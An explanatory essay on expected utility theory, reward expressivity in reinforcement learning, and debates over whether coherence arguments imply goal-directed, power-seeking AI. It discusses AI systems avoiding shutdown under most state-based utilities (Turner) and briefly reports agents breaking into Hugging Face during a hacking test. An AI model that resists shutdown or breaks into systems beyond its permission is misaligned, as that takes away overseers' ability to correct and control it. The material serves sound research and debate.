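The last term is the same whatever she decides. If she cares only about results, v is constant and the best d maximises u(x(d)), as long as p is above zero. A lower p shrinks the gains and losses from every decision by the same factor, so the best d stays the same. If she cares only about the decision, u is constant and the best d maximises v(d), whatever p is. If she cares about both, a lower p gives results less weight, so the best d can change.

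For example, suppose someone is dividing a sum of money with a charity. She feels she ought to give a quarter of it but would rather keep the money. Let v(d) = −7(0.25 − d)² and u(x(d)) = −d, where d is the share she gives. The best share is then 0.25 − p/14, where p is the probability that her decision counts. She gives about 18% if her decision is certain to count and almost 25% if it has a 1% chance of counting.

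Chen and Schonger prove that the prediction for people who care only about results holds whenever their preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and respect stochastic dominance, even if they don't maximize expected utility. If such a person strictly preferred the result of another decision, switching would give her a dominating lottery at every p, so she would switch at every p. People who violate independence, as in the Allais paradox, can still meet these conditions, so a change in d is better evidence against pure consequentialism than it would be if the test assumed independence.

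In the laboratory experiment in Zurich, subjects aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. They sealed their decisions in envelopes, and a wheel determined which envelopes the experimenters would open. The experimenters shredded the others unread. The chance of a decision counting was either 3/16 or 15/16. If it didn't count, the charity received nothing in one version and the whole sum in the other.

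| Chance that the decision counts | Average share given, if the charity otherwise gets nothing | Average share given, if it otherwise gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| 15/16 | 28% | 20% |
| 3/16 | 40% | 34% |

Overall, subjects gave 25% when their decisions would probably count and 38% when they probably wouldn't.

In both versions, subjects gave more when their decision was less likely to count. This helps to rule out the explanation that they wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, say 30%. Someone with that aim should give more at the lower chance if the charity otherwise gets nothing. But if the charity otherwise gets everything, she should give nothing when her decision has a 3/16 chance of counting, because the charity already receives 81% on average without her gift.

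The second experiment, on the website Mechanical Turk, had 902 subjects. After typing out three paragraphs, each could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross, and the decision counted with probability 1%, 5%, 33%, 67% or 100%. On average, subjects donated 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. In this experiment, the researchers saw every decision, so subjects may have wanted to impress them even when no money would change hands.

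The statistical evidence is not very strong. The laboratory experiment had 264 subjects, but Chen and Schonger could analyse only the 71 decisions in the envelopes they opened. In a simple regression, the laboratory effect was significant only at the 10% level, though a comparison of medians was significant at 5%. The online effect was significant at 5% overall but not within any of the four versions, which differed in what the charity received if the decision didn't count. In an earlier draft, they reported that donations were 50–85% higher at low probabilities and estimated that deontological motives make up 40–58% of moral decision-making. The published paper reports smaller increases and no estimate of that share.

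Subjects might also have thought less carefully when their decisions were unlikely to count. Chen and Schonger answer that people in the laboratory took about as long to decide whatever the probability, but careless decisions aren't necessarily faster. With a 1% chance of counting, the 50-cent bonus is worth half a cent on average, so some people may have picked a number at random. Random picks average 50%, so they would raise the average of a group that otherwise gave 18%. If 28% of the subjects in the 1% group picked at random, the group would give 27% on average, as it did. This explanation is much less plausible for the laboratory, where over half the subjects in the low-probability group would have had to pick at random.

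The effect, if real, may not come from a sense of duty. The function v includes anything a person gets from the decision itself, such as the pleasure of thinking of herself as generous, and she keeps that pleasure even if the envelope is shredded. Chen and Schonger distinguish duty from self-image, which economists often treat as an investment with later benefits, but we can't tell from a change in d which of the two is responsible.

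The test also can't detect people with absolute duties, because someone who puts duty first and uses results only to break ties makes the same decision at every p, just like someone who cares only about results. Each subject saw only one probability, so we can't tell which individuals would have changed their decisions.

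## Rankings of whole policies

An agent who acts repeatedly follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Given how the world responds to her actions, each policy produces a lottery over histories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. The theorem applies with histories as the outcomes, and a policy's utility is the expected utility of its lottery.

### Any policy can be the best one

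Rohin Shah pointed out that every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. For any policy, the utility of a history can be the number of days on which the agent does what the policy prescribes. If the policy is to lie to a friend on every third day and tell the truth otherwise, following it for 30 days has a utility of 30, while lying on one wrong day lowers the utility to 29.

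A researcher who had published a similar construction replied that it can fail when an episode can end early. For example, a policy might say to stop at the first of ten steps but, if the agent is still going, to carry on until the end. Stopping at the first step scores 1. Carrying on scores 0 at that step and 1 at each of the other nine, so the agent gets 9 by departing from the policy. The researcher's correction is to score 0 at every step after a departure. Shah agreed and said he had been assuming that the process never ends. A simpler fix is to score 0 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. Following the policy then scores 0 however long the episode lasts, and any departure that has a chance of happening lowers the average score.

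Like a single choice, a whole policy can never count against the claim that an agent maximises a utility function, even if we know what the agent would do in every situation.

### Left or right

The claim can fail if we also know how the agent ranks the policies she doesn't follow. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations arises, and the agent goes left or right in each, so she has four possible policies.

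| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left |
| Always right | right | right |
| Left on heads | left | right |
| Right on heads | right | left |

If an agent picks "always left" or "always right" with equal probability, each of the four histories (heads and left, heads and right, tails and left, tails and right) has probability 1/4. An equal mixture of the other two policies gives the same probabilities. So the two uniform policies have the same average utility as the two split ones, whatever utilities the histories have. If the agent prefers both uniform policies to both split ones, she fails the equal-mixtures test, so no utility function over histories fits her ranking. This conclusion also holds for a biased coin.

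Of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies, only 8 fit a utility function over histories. The best policy must take the better action in each situation and the worst policy must take the worse one, so the two differ in every situation. Any of the four policies can still rank first. With three situations there are eight policies, and only 96 of their 40,320 strict rankings fit.

The excluded preferences can be reasonable. Suppose the coin decides which of two equally guilty defendants comes before a judge. She may prefer a policy of treating them the same, whether by convicting or releasing, to a policy of treating them differently. But only one will appear, and the history doesn't record what she would have done with the other.

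A dislike of variable results can cause the same conflict. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. It values a policy at its average total minus a penalty for variance. If the chances are equal and we simply subtract the variance, we get these values:

| Policy | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Value |
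|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Choose the opposite of what chance gave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Choose the same as chance gave | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A preference for higher totals would explain why the best policy ranks first. But the best and worst policies both choose 1 after chance has given 1, so they aren't opposites, and no utility function over histories fits the whole ranking.

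### Putting the policy into the outcome

We can remove the conflict by including the policy in the outcome, so that "she went left on heads, and would have gone left on tails" is a different outcome from "she went left on heads, but would have gone right on tails". Every ranking of finitely many policies is then compatible with expected utility maximization, for the same reason that every ranking of actions was once the outcome included the action.

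For actions, the theory can still rule out some rankings if we allow only one adjustment, such as a fixed penalty for lying. Even that restriction doesn't help with policies when there are two situations. If the only adjustment is a fixed bonus (or penalty) for policies that do the same thing in both situations, we can choose four quantities: an overall level, the advantage of left over right on heads, the same advantage on tails, and the bonus. These let us give the four policies any values we like, so all 24 rankings fit.

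With three situations, the theory still rules out some rankings of policies, even for someone who gives a bonus to uniform ones. An equal mixture of left-left-right and right-right-left gives the same histories, with the same probabilities, as an equal mixture of left-right-left and right-left-right. None of these four policies earns the bonus, so whatever its size, nobody can prefer both policies in one pair to both in the other.

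### Histories and states

Shah's construction depends on histories that record what the agent did. It generally fails if utility depends only on the state of the world at the end. Suppose someone pays to trade one holiday for another, pays again for a third, and pays once more to get the first one back. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence of trades above every other history. But if utility depends only on which holiday she ends up with and how much money she has left, and she prefers more money to less, she would have done better to keep the first holiday.

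Utilities over final states also cannot represent many reasonable preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) contrasts chess and tennis, where only the final result matters, with gymnastics and diving, where the whole performance matters. Someone who objects to a lie that leaves no trace in the final state also cares about more than that state.

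If each state contains a full record of the past, a utility function over states can represent any preferences that one over histories can. Defining utility over states therefore restricts preferences only if we specify what the state leaves out.

### Rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent usually receives a number, its reward, at each step and tries to maximise the expected total. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", maximising expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

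In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested a precise version of this claim. They assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and Markov rewards. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward from a fixed starting state. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a given length. For each kind of task, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

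One kind of failure resembles the left-right example. Suppose someone travels to a restaurant district by train or bus and then eats Italian or Thai food. The train and the Italian restaurant are treats, and she wants exactly one treat that evening, so she prefers Thai food after the train and Italian food after the bus. The first preference requires a higher reward for Thai food, while the second requires a higher reward for Italian. A reward for dinner that depends only on her being in the district and what she eats can't meet both requirements.

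The agent here goes through both situations, unlike in the coin example, so the history records both choices. A utility function over histories can assign 1 to evenings with exactly one treat and 0 to the rest. A Markov reward can do the same if the state also includes how she travelled or how much money she has left.

Whether a reward can express a task can also depend on how strictly we read the task. Suppose every evening with at least one treat is acceptable. If the three acceptable policies must be equally good, the train must earn the same as the bus and Italian food the same as Thai, so the evening without treats is as good as the others. If the acceptable policies only have to be better than the unacceptable one, we can give each treat a reward of 1. Without discounting, the acceptable evenings then earn 2, 1 and 1, and the evening without treats earns 0.

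The other kind of failure involves preferences about situations that never arise. Someone may prefer to be a person who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody will ever offer her one. The policies "refuse" and "accept" then give the same histories, so no reward or utility function over histories can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because they define goals in terms of what the agent experiences. This assumption restricts what people may care about, and it doesn't follow from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

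### Which preferences have a reward?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with an agent whose preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four axioms. They assume a countable set of states, and that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. They then add one of three conditions, each stronger than the one before:

- Memorylessness: when the agent compares two possible futures from the same state, how she got there makes no difference.
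- Additivity: changing the earlier part of a history leaves her preferences between later parts unchanged, even when each is only one branch of a larger lottery.
- Path-obliviousness: how she compares such branches depends only on the states in which they end.

Each condition holds exactly when utility has a certain form. For path-obliviousness, the theorem also assumes that all states can be reached from a single state. The last column counts strict rankings of the four combinations of journey and dinner for the evening out.

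| Condition added | Utility of a history | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | any number | 24 |
| Memorylessness | r + m × the utility of the rest | 12 |
| Additivity | r + the utility of the rest | 8 |
| Path-obliviousness | value of the last state − value of the first | 0, because the journeys tie |

In the middle rows, r is the reward for the first step, and m is a positive multiplier that scales the importance of everything after it. Suppose the train earns 1 and the bus 0, and Italian food earns 2 and Thai food 1. The bus is slow, so she arrives hungry, and dinner matters four times as much as it would after the train. Bus and Thai is then worth 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, while train and Italian is worth 1 + 2 = 3. She ranks bus and Thai higher even though she prefers the train to the bus and Italian food to Thai. Memorylessness allows this ranking, but additivity rules it out unless we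 make her hunger part of the state.

Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is the best policy for some Markov reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct such a reward by giving +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. When episodes can end early, this has the same flaw as Shah's construction, and replacing +1 with 0 fixes it in the same way. So even though the strict reward format excludes two thirds of the rankings in this example, it can still make any such policy the best one.

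Bowling and colleagues drop the assumption that the current state determines the chances of what happens next. They assume finitely many possible observations and actions, and preferences over lotteries of finite histories. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, beyond some length, its histories are always at least as good. The four axioms alone then guarantee a reward for each step, equal to the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far. But an agent may have to remember the whole history to calculate it.

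To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. If A and B are lotteries over histories and tA and tB are the same lotteries with t placed first, then

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

The axiom can't be stated in terms of utilities, so it expresses the same requirement using lotteries. When γ(t) = 1/2, the agent must be indifferent between a lottery that gives tA with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and one that gives tB with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. When γ(t) = 1, all these probabilities become 1/2, and the agent must be indifferent to which of the two histories t delays, even if she strongly prefers one of them.

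The five axioms hold if and only if a utility function of the form

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

represents her preferences. This is the memoryless form with a multiplier of at most 1. The discount can differ from step to step, whereas the usual practice is to fix one number for all of them. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with the argument that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

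The woman who wants exactly one treat violates the fifth axiom, because her preference between dinners reverses depending on her journey. According to Bowling and colleagues, the agent that dislikes variance also violates it when the penalty on variance is so large that the agent's best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave. If the state records the first payoff, a Markov reward can make this policy the best one. But recording the first payoff isn't always enough to express the agent's whole ranking of policies. With the smaller penalty we used above, no utility function over histories represents the ranking, so adding more of the history to the state can't help.

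### Rankings that no utility over histories can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 methods of specifying an agent's objective. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that any discount factor is constant, and that policies may randomise but depend only on the current state. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

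Utility functions over histories can express some rankings of policies that discounted Markov rewards cannot. Suppose an agent wants only to leave a room at some point, however late. Any policy that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually, so all such policies are equally good, and never leaving is worse. A utility of 1 for histories in which the agent leaves and 0 for those in which it stays forever gives this ranking. Discounted Markov rewards cannot give it, because a policy's value under them changes continuously with its probabilities. If every positive probability of leaving had the same value, a probability of zero would have that value too.

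Some rankings of policies cannot be represented even by expected utility over histories. For example, an objective might be to produce a particular history with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for a higher probability. This violates independence. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.6 is better than one that succeeds with probability 0.4, but if we mix each 50-50 with a policy that always succeeds, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.7, and the two mixtures tie.

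If we assign numbers directly to policies, we can express such thresholds and also distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. But we still can't represent every complete and transitive ranking this way. When policies can randomise, there are infinitely many of them, and some lexicographic rankings of them have no utility function, like the ranking that put hours of help before cheerfulness.

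Several rewards, with a required minimum for each, can sometimes specify a set of acceptable policies that no single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such rewards to exist, and shows that they always exist for a set of deterministic policies. (Policies that differ only in situations that never arise have to count as the same.) In the left-right example, suppose only the two split policies are acceptable. We can require the agent to go left with probability at least 1/2 and right with probability at least 1/2. Both uniform policies fail, but tossing a coin to choose between them passes. An agent who accepts this mixture but rejects both of its parts violates independence.

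Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate the axioms are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. Their theorems don't settle this, because they show only which rankings each format can produce. The judge who wants to treat two defendants alike seems to have a real concern, so at least some of the excluded rankings shouldn't be dismissed as irrational.

### Rewards in order of priority

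An agent who gives safety absolute priority violates continuity, as the agent with an absolute ban on lying did. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity but keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and a version of memorylessness that allows for final events, after which nothing matters. An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they can be represented by giving each event a list of rewards and comparing the expected totals lexicographically, as in Hausner's theorem.

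The axioms don't determine how long the list is. To get a list of two, the paper adds a "Safety First" axiom that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries. The agent then ranks policies by their probability of staying safe, and breaks ties by the expected utility of the safe histories. In the paper's illustration, an agent gives up a high reward to pass through fewer dangerous states, but takes the higher reward from a state where both directions are equally dangerous.

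If there are finitely many states and actions, and every entry in the list is discounted, such an agent still has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting point. An agent that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another may need to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which their agent satisfies and an agent with such a limit can violate.

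When a known environment has only finitely many policies, a single number can give the same ranking if the penalty for the unsafe outcome is large enough, as with the ban on lying. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the environment changes, the penalty may have to change too, because a new policy could be safer by a smaller margin and do worse in other ways.

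## Whether the theorem predicts how an AI system will behave

Some AI safety researchers have used results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to predict that capable AI systems will pursue goals in the world. They argue that a capable system will avoid dominated choices, which leave it worse off by its own standards than another choice it could have made. In their view, a system that avoids all such choices maximises expected utility, and therefore pursues goals. It may then become dangerous, because most goals are easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off.

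Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defended the link between dominated choices and utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). One of his examples is a hospital with a limited budget. If it pays $1 million for a treatment that saves one life and turns down another that would save two for the same money, it could swap them and save an extra life at no extra cost. Once no such swap is left, the hospital is in effect funding treatments up to some cost per life and refusing those above it, so we can describe it as trading money for lives at a fixed rate.

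Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems will want to be rational, will turn their goals into utility functions, and will protect those functions from change. But he defined an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". He therefore assumed the goals that the prediction has to derive from a utility function.

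### From a utility function to a goal

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to that last step. For any policy, he constructs a utility function that assigns utility to a history whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, so every policy is optimal for some utility function. This holds for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. None of them seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit them by offering trades, because they don't want anything a trader could take away.

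Shah argues that these agents can't be dismissed as stupid, because an agent could contain an excellent model of the world and still twitch if nothing connected the model to its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that conclusion depends on facts about the people who build agents and can't be derived from the theorem.

The missing premise is that the agent cares about future outcomes, rather than about its actions or the whole course of history. Shah's point also affects the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This slight error is harmless. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about something important and lead the agent to pursue it.

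Shah does expect an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time. An explicit function has to be fairly simple, and he thinks simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### When the claim has content

A critic called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility. He argued that the theorems are informative once we decide what counts as a resource and a result. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we can ask whether it could have found more food with the same energy. If it could, either the bacterium is inefficient or we have misjudged its goal.

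Shah accepted this. He also conceded that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous if we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour, and said he might then change the title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk".

A policy already covers what the agent would do in every situation, and every policy fits some utility function over histories. To rule out such a function, we also need to know what the agent would choose if it had different options, with the outcomes described in the same way. In the left-right example, we would need to know that the agent would pick each uniform policy over each split one when those were its only two options. No utility function over histories fits those four choices.

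We can often run such tests on an actual system. Shah was criticizing a more abstract argument, which assumes only that a future AI system is intelligent. He asked how anyone could infer the system's counterfactual behaviour from that assumption alone.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's objection addresses logical implication rather than probability, which is what matters. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely.

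She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without mornings. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

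Grace describes three ways systems could become more coherent. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might revise them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that the revised agent would usually resemble the old one. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to want one particular sequence of purchases. The revised agent would waste less and so have a larger effect on the world, just as a company that sticks to one strategy achieves more than one that changes strategy with each new chief executive.

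Grace's argument requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together, and in the other, a couple can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument. It is harder to say what in a machine corresponds to the couple. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to find goals by watching behaviour and by probing a system's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, it may be impossible to check whether a given system is under the pressure Grace describes.

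The pressure also leaves many preferences unchanged. Grace accepts that an agent which consistently pays more for red balls on Tuesdays has no internal reason to change. The same is true of an agent with a fixed penalty for lying. The designers of such an agent might still have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better.

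Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions. She also doubts that a truly incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in a system that is already minimally goal-directed. So her argument could explain how weak goals become stronger, but not how a system gets its first goals.

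### What most utility functions favour

AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (2021), he found that the answer depends on whether utility is assigned only to what the agent observes or also to its actions.

For example, a robot might first decide whether to shut down or stay on, and then issue one of three commands. Each command leads to a different final state if the robot is on, but does nothing if it is off, so the final state is then always "off". There are four final states but six histories, because a history records the command even when it has no effect.

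| What has utility | Strict rankings | Rankings whose best option requires staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | 24 | 18 |
| Histories, including commands | 720 | 360 |

If we pick a ranking of final states at random, the robot stays on with probability 3/4. With 99 commands leading to 99 different states, the probability would be 99/100. But if we pick a ranking of histories at random, the probability is 1/2 no matter how many commands there are, because each command gives one history with the robot on and one with it off.

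Turner proved that in the limit where an agent cares about the distant future as much as the present, optimal policies tend to steer towards situations that keep more final states within reach. Some reward functions still make twitching or doing nothing optimal, but under his assumptions most don't. Learning that an agent maximises some utility function is therefore evidence that it will keep its options open if the function is over states, but not if it is over full histories.

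One objection is that developers don't pick rewards at random. Turner grants that his theorems don't rule this out, but thinks we can still learn a lot from them about the pressures that optimisation creates. The example supports a modest version of his view. If we know only that a system's utility depends on final states, we should expect it to avoid shutdown more often than not. But if a developer deliberately gives "off" the highest utility, the system will shut down every time.

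### Simplicity

The researcher who corrected Shah's construction had another reason to expect agents to have goals. Most policies over histories are too complicated for any real agent to implement. An agent that receives one of ten observations at each of 100 steps could face 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store an independently chosen action for each. Any real agent must therefore follow a policy with a much shorter description, and "do whatever achieves this goal" is a short description of much complicated behaviour.

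This excludes the agent that looks up each action in an enormous random table. But it doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator connected to its motors, or the agent that prefers the letter "A". A goal is the simpler explanation only when the behaviour is both complicated and effective. For example, a system that beats every opponent at chess is easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its moves.

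Laurent Orseau and colleagues turn this idea into a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare whether a system's behaviour is better explained by planning towards a goal or by a simple rule from inputs to outputs. A system can fit some utility function perfectly and still count as a device if the rule explains its behaviour better.

### The 2026 exchange

In a 2026 comment under the essay, Yudkowsky replied to Shah that the objection "seems to completely miss how the actual argument works". If a system pays to trade fruit in a circle, someone can always say that it wanted that history of trades. But developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards later results, so training will penalise circular strategies, and Yudkowsky expects it to eliminate any preference for circular histories. He adds that evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they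 rank what they want.

As evidence, he cited an incident from that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. The break-in suggests that the agents cared about results, but it is much weaker evidence that they rank all results consistently, since an agent with a few cyclic preferences could have done the same.

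Another commenter answered that the argument makes two claims, that outcomes are what matter to the agent and that a highly competent agent of that kind will seek resources and power. Shah's point was that the argument needs both, since a competent agent might want only to act at random without planning ahead. The commenter agreed that training could make outcomes matter to a system, especially when developers reward it for answers that a program can check. He expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he regards this as a prediction about what developers will do, which needs its own defence and could be wrong.

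He illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers who run a pretend stock market. They don't care how much play money they end up with, and they trade to move prices to numbers they find funny. Anyone who did want the money could easily take it from them. A third participant replied that this would soon change, because the teenagers would run out of money and only people with consistent strategies would still be trading.

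That reply works for a market, where traders who lose money lose influence. It applies less clearly to an AI system, whose developer decides whether to keep it running. Training can also reward actions directly, for example when graders mark down a lie regardless of the outcome. A system trained this way might keep a preference against lying because that preference earned reward.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to anyone who uses Shah's construction to predict that AI systems will behave like the twitching robot. Shah never predicted that, and has said that people will probably build goal-directed agents, which he thinks more likely since the success of reinforcement learning. But Yudkowsky's critic in the exchange is right that the evidence comes from training. An observer who knew how developers trained a system could predict, without the theorem, that it would choose actions for their results.

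### Does breaking the axioms cost anything?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step of the argument. He says that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that preferences which violate the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. To show that agents with such preferences lose something, we need a separate money pump argument, which has its own assumptions about how agents behave over a series of choices.

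Thornley concentrates on completeness. The agent in the earlier example has no view about how cancelling honestly compares with lying, whether or not she gets a free coffee for cancelling honestly. She plans to cancel honestly and get the coffee. Since she doesn't prefer that to lying, she may switch to lying. Since she doesn't prefer lying to cancelling honestly without the coffee, she may then switch to that, losing the coffee for nothing.

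But she can avoid this loss without filling the gap in her preferences, by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up honesty with coffee for the lie, she refuses to trade the lie for honesty without coffee. No utility function represents her preferences, because she still has no view about how lying compares with honesty.

After her first switch, the rule makes her act as if she had complete preferences, because she then treats lying as better than plain honest cancellation. But nothing determined whether she would make that switch, and the utilities that fit her later choices depend on it. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems preference gaps of this kind on purpose. A system with no preference between being shut down sooner or later would have no reason to give up anything to influence the timing.

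Others think that such objections miss the larger trend. One participant argues that humans are more coherent than mice, and that the closer a system comes to full coherence, the less often we will see it depart from expected utility maximization. This claim covers capable systems in general, so we can test it on existing ones.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They gave models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world and asked which state each model would prefer. The models therefore ranked outcomes, not their own actions.

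A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model chooses x 84% of the time, for example, the gap between the two means is about one standard deviation of the difference.

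Larger models gave more consistent answers. The probability of finding a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, while random strict preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested expected utility directly. They included lotteries among the options, fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap between the two numbers was smaller in larger models, both when the lotteries stated their probabilities and when the models had to judge how likely each outcome was.

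Von Neumann and Morgenstern infer the spacing of utilities from choices between gambles, while Mazeika and colleagues infer it from how often a model changes its answer. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail Mazeika and colleagues' test if the consistency of its answers didn't track the utilities implied by its choices between gambles. If an agent never changed its answers, their method would produce only a ranking, with no spacing to test.

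A small average gap can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model ignored probabilities and placed every lottery's utility halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. It would be exactly right about even gambles. With a 0.8 chance of the better outcome, it would be wrong by only three tenths of the distance between the two. The strongest test would be to vary the probabilities, keep the outcomes the same, and check whether the lottery's utility changes in proportion.

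Another difficulty is that language models often favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears exactly indifferent. But it might instead not rank the two outcomes at all, like the agent in Thornley's example. We could test this by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the model now chooses it in both positions. An indifferent model should, but a model that doesn't rank the outcomes may still pick whichever comes first.

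Even perfect scores would not show that a model's preferences depend only on outcomes, because the questions were about states of the world. To test that, we would have to offer the model two actions, one of which involves a lie, with the same lottery over outcomes, and see whether it is indifferent between them. We would also have to check whether it acts on its answer when it can actually tell the lie.

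A 2026 paper from Anthropic, known as the "Hot Mess" paper, uses "coherence" in a different sense. It divides a model's errors into a part that is the same on every attempt and a part that varies, and treats the varying part as incoherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as extremely coherent. The measure also doesn't show whether a model violates the axioms, since an agent with cyclic preferences can give the same answers on every attempt, and an agent that is indifferent between two options can satisfy all four axioms while choosing a different one each time.
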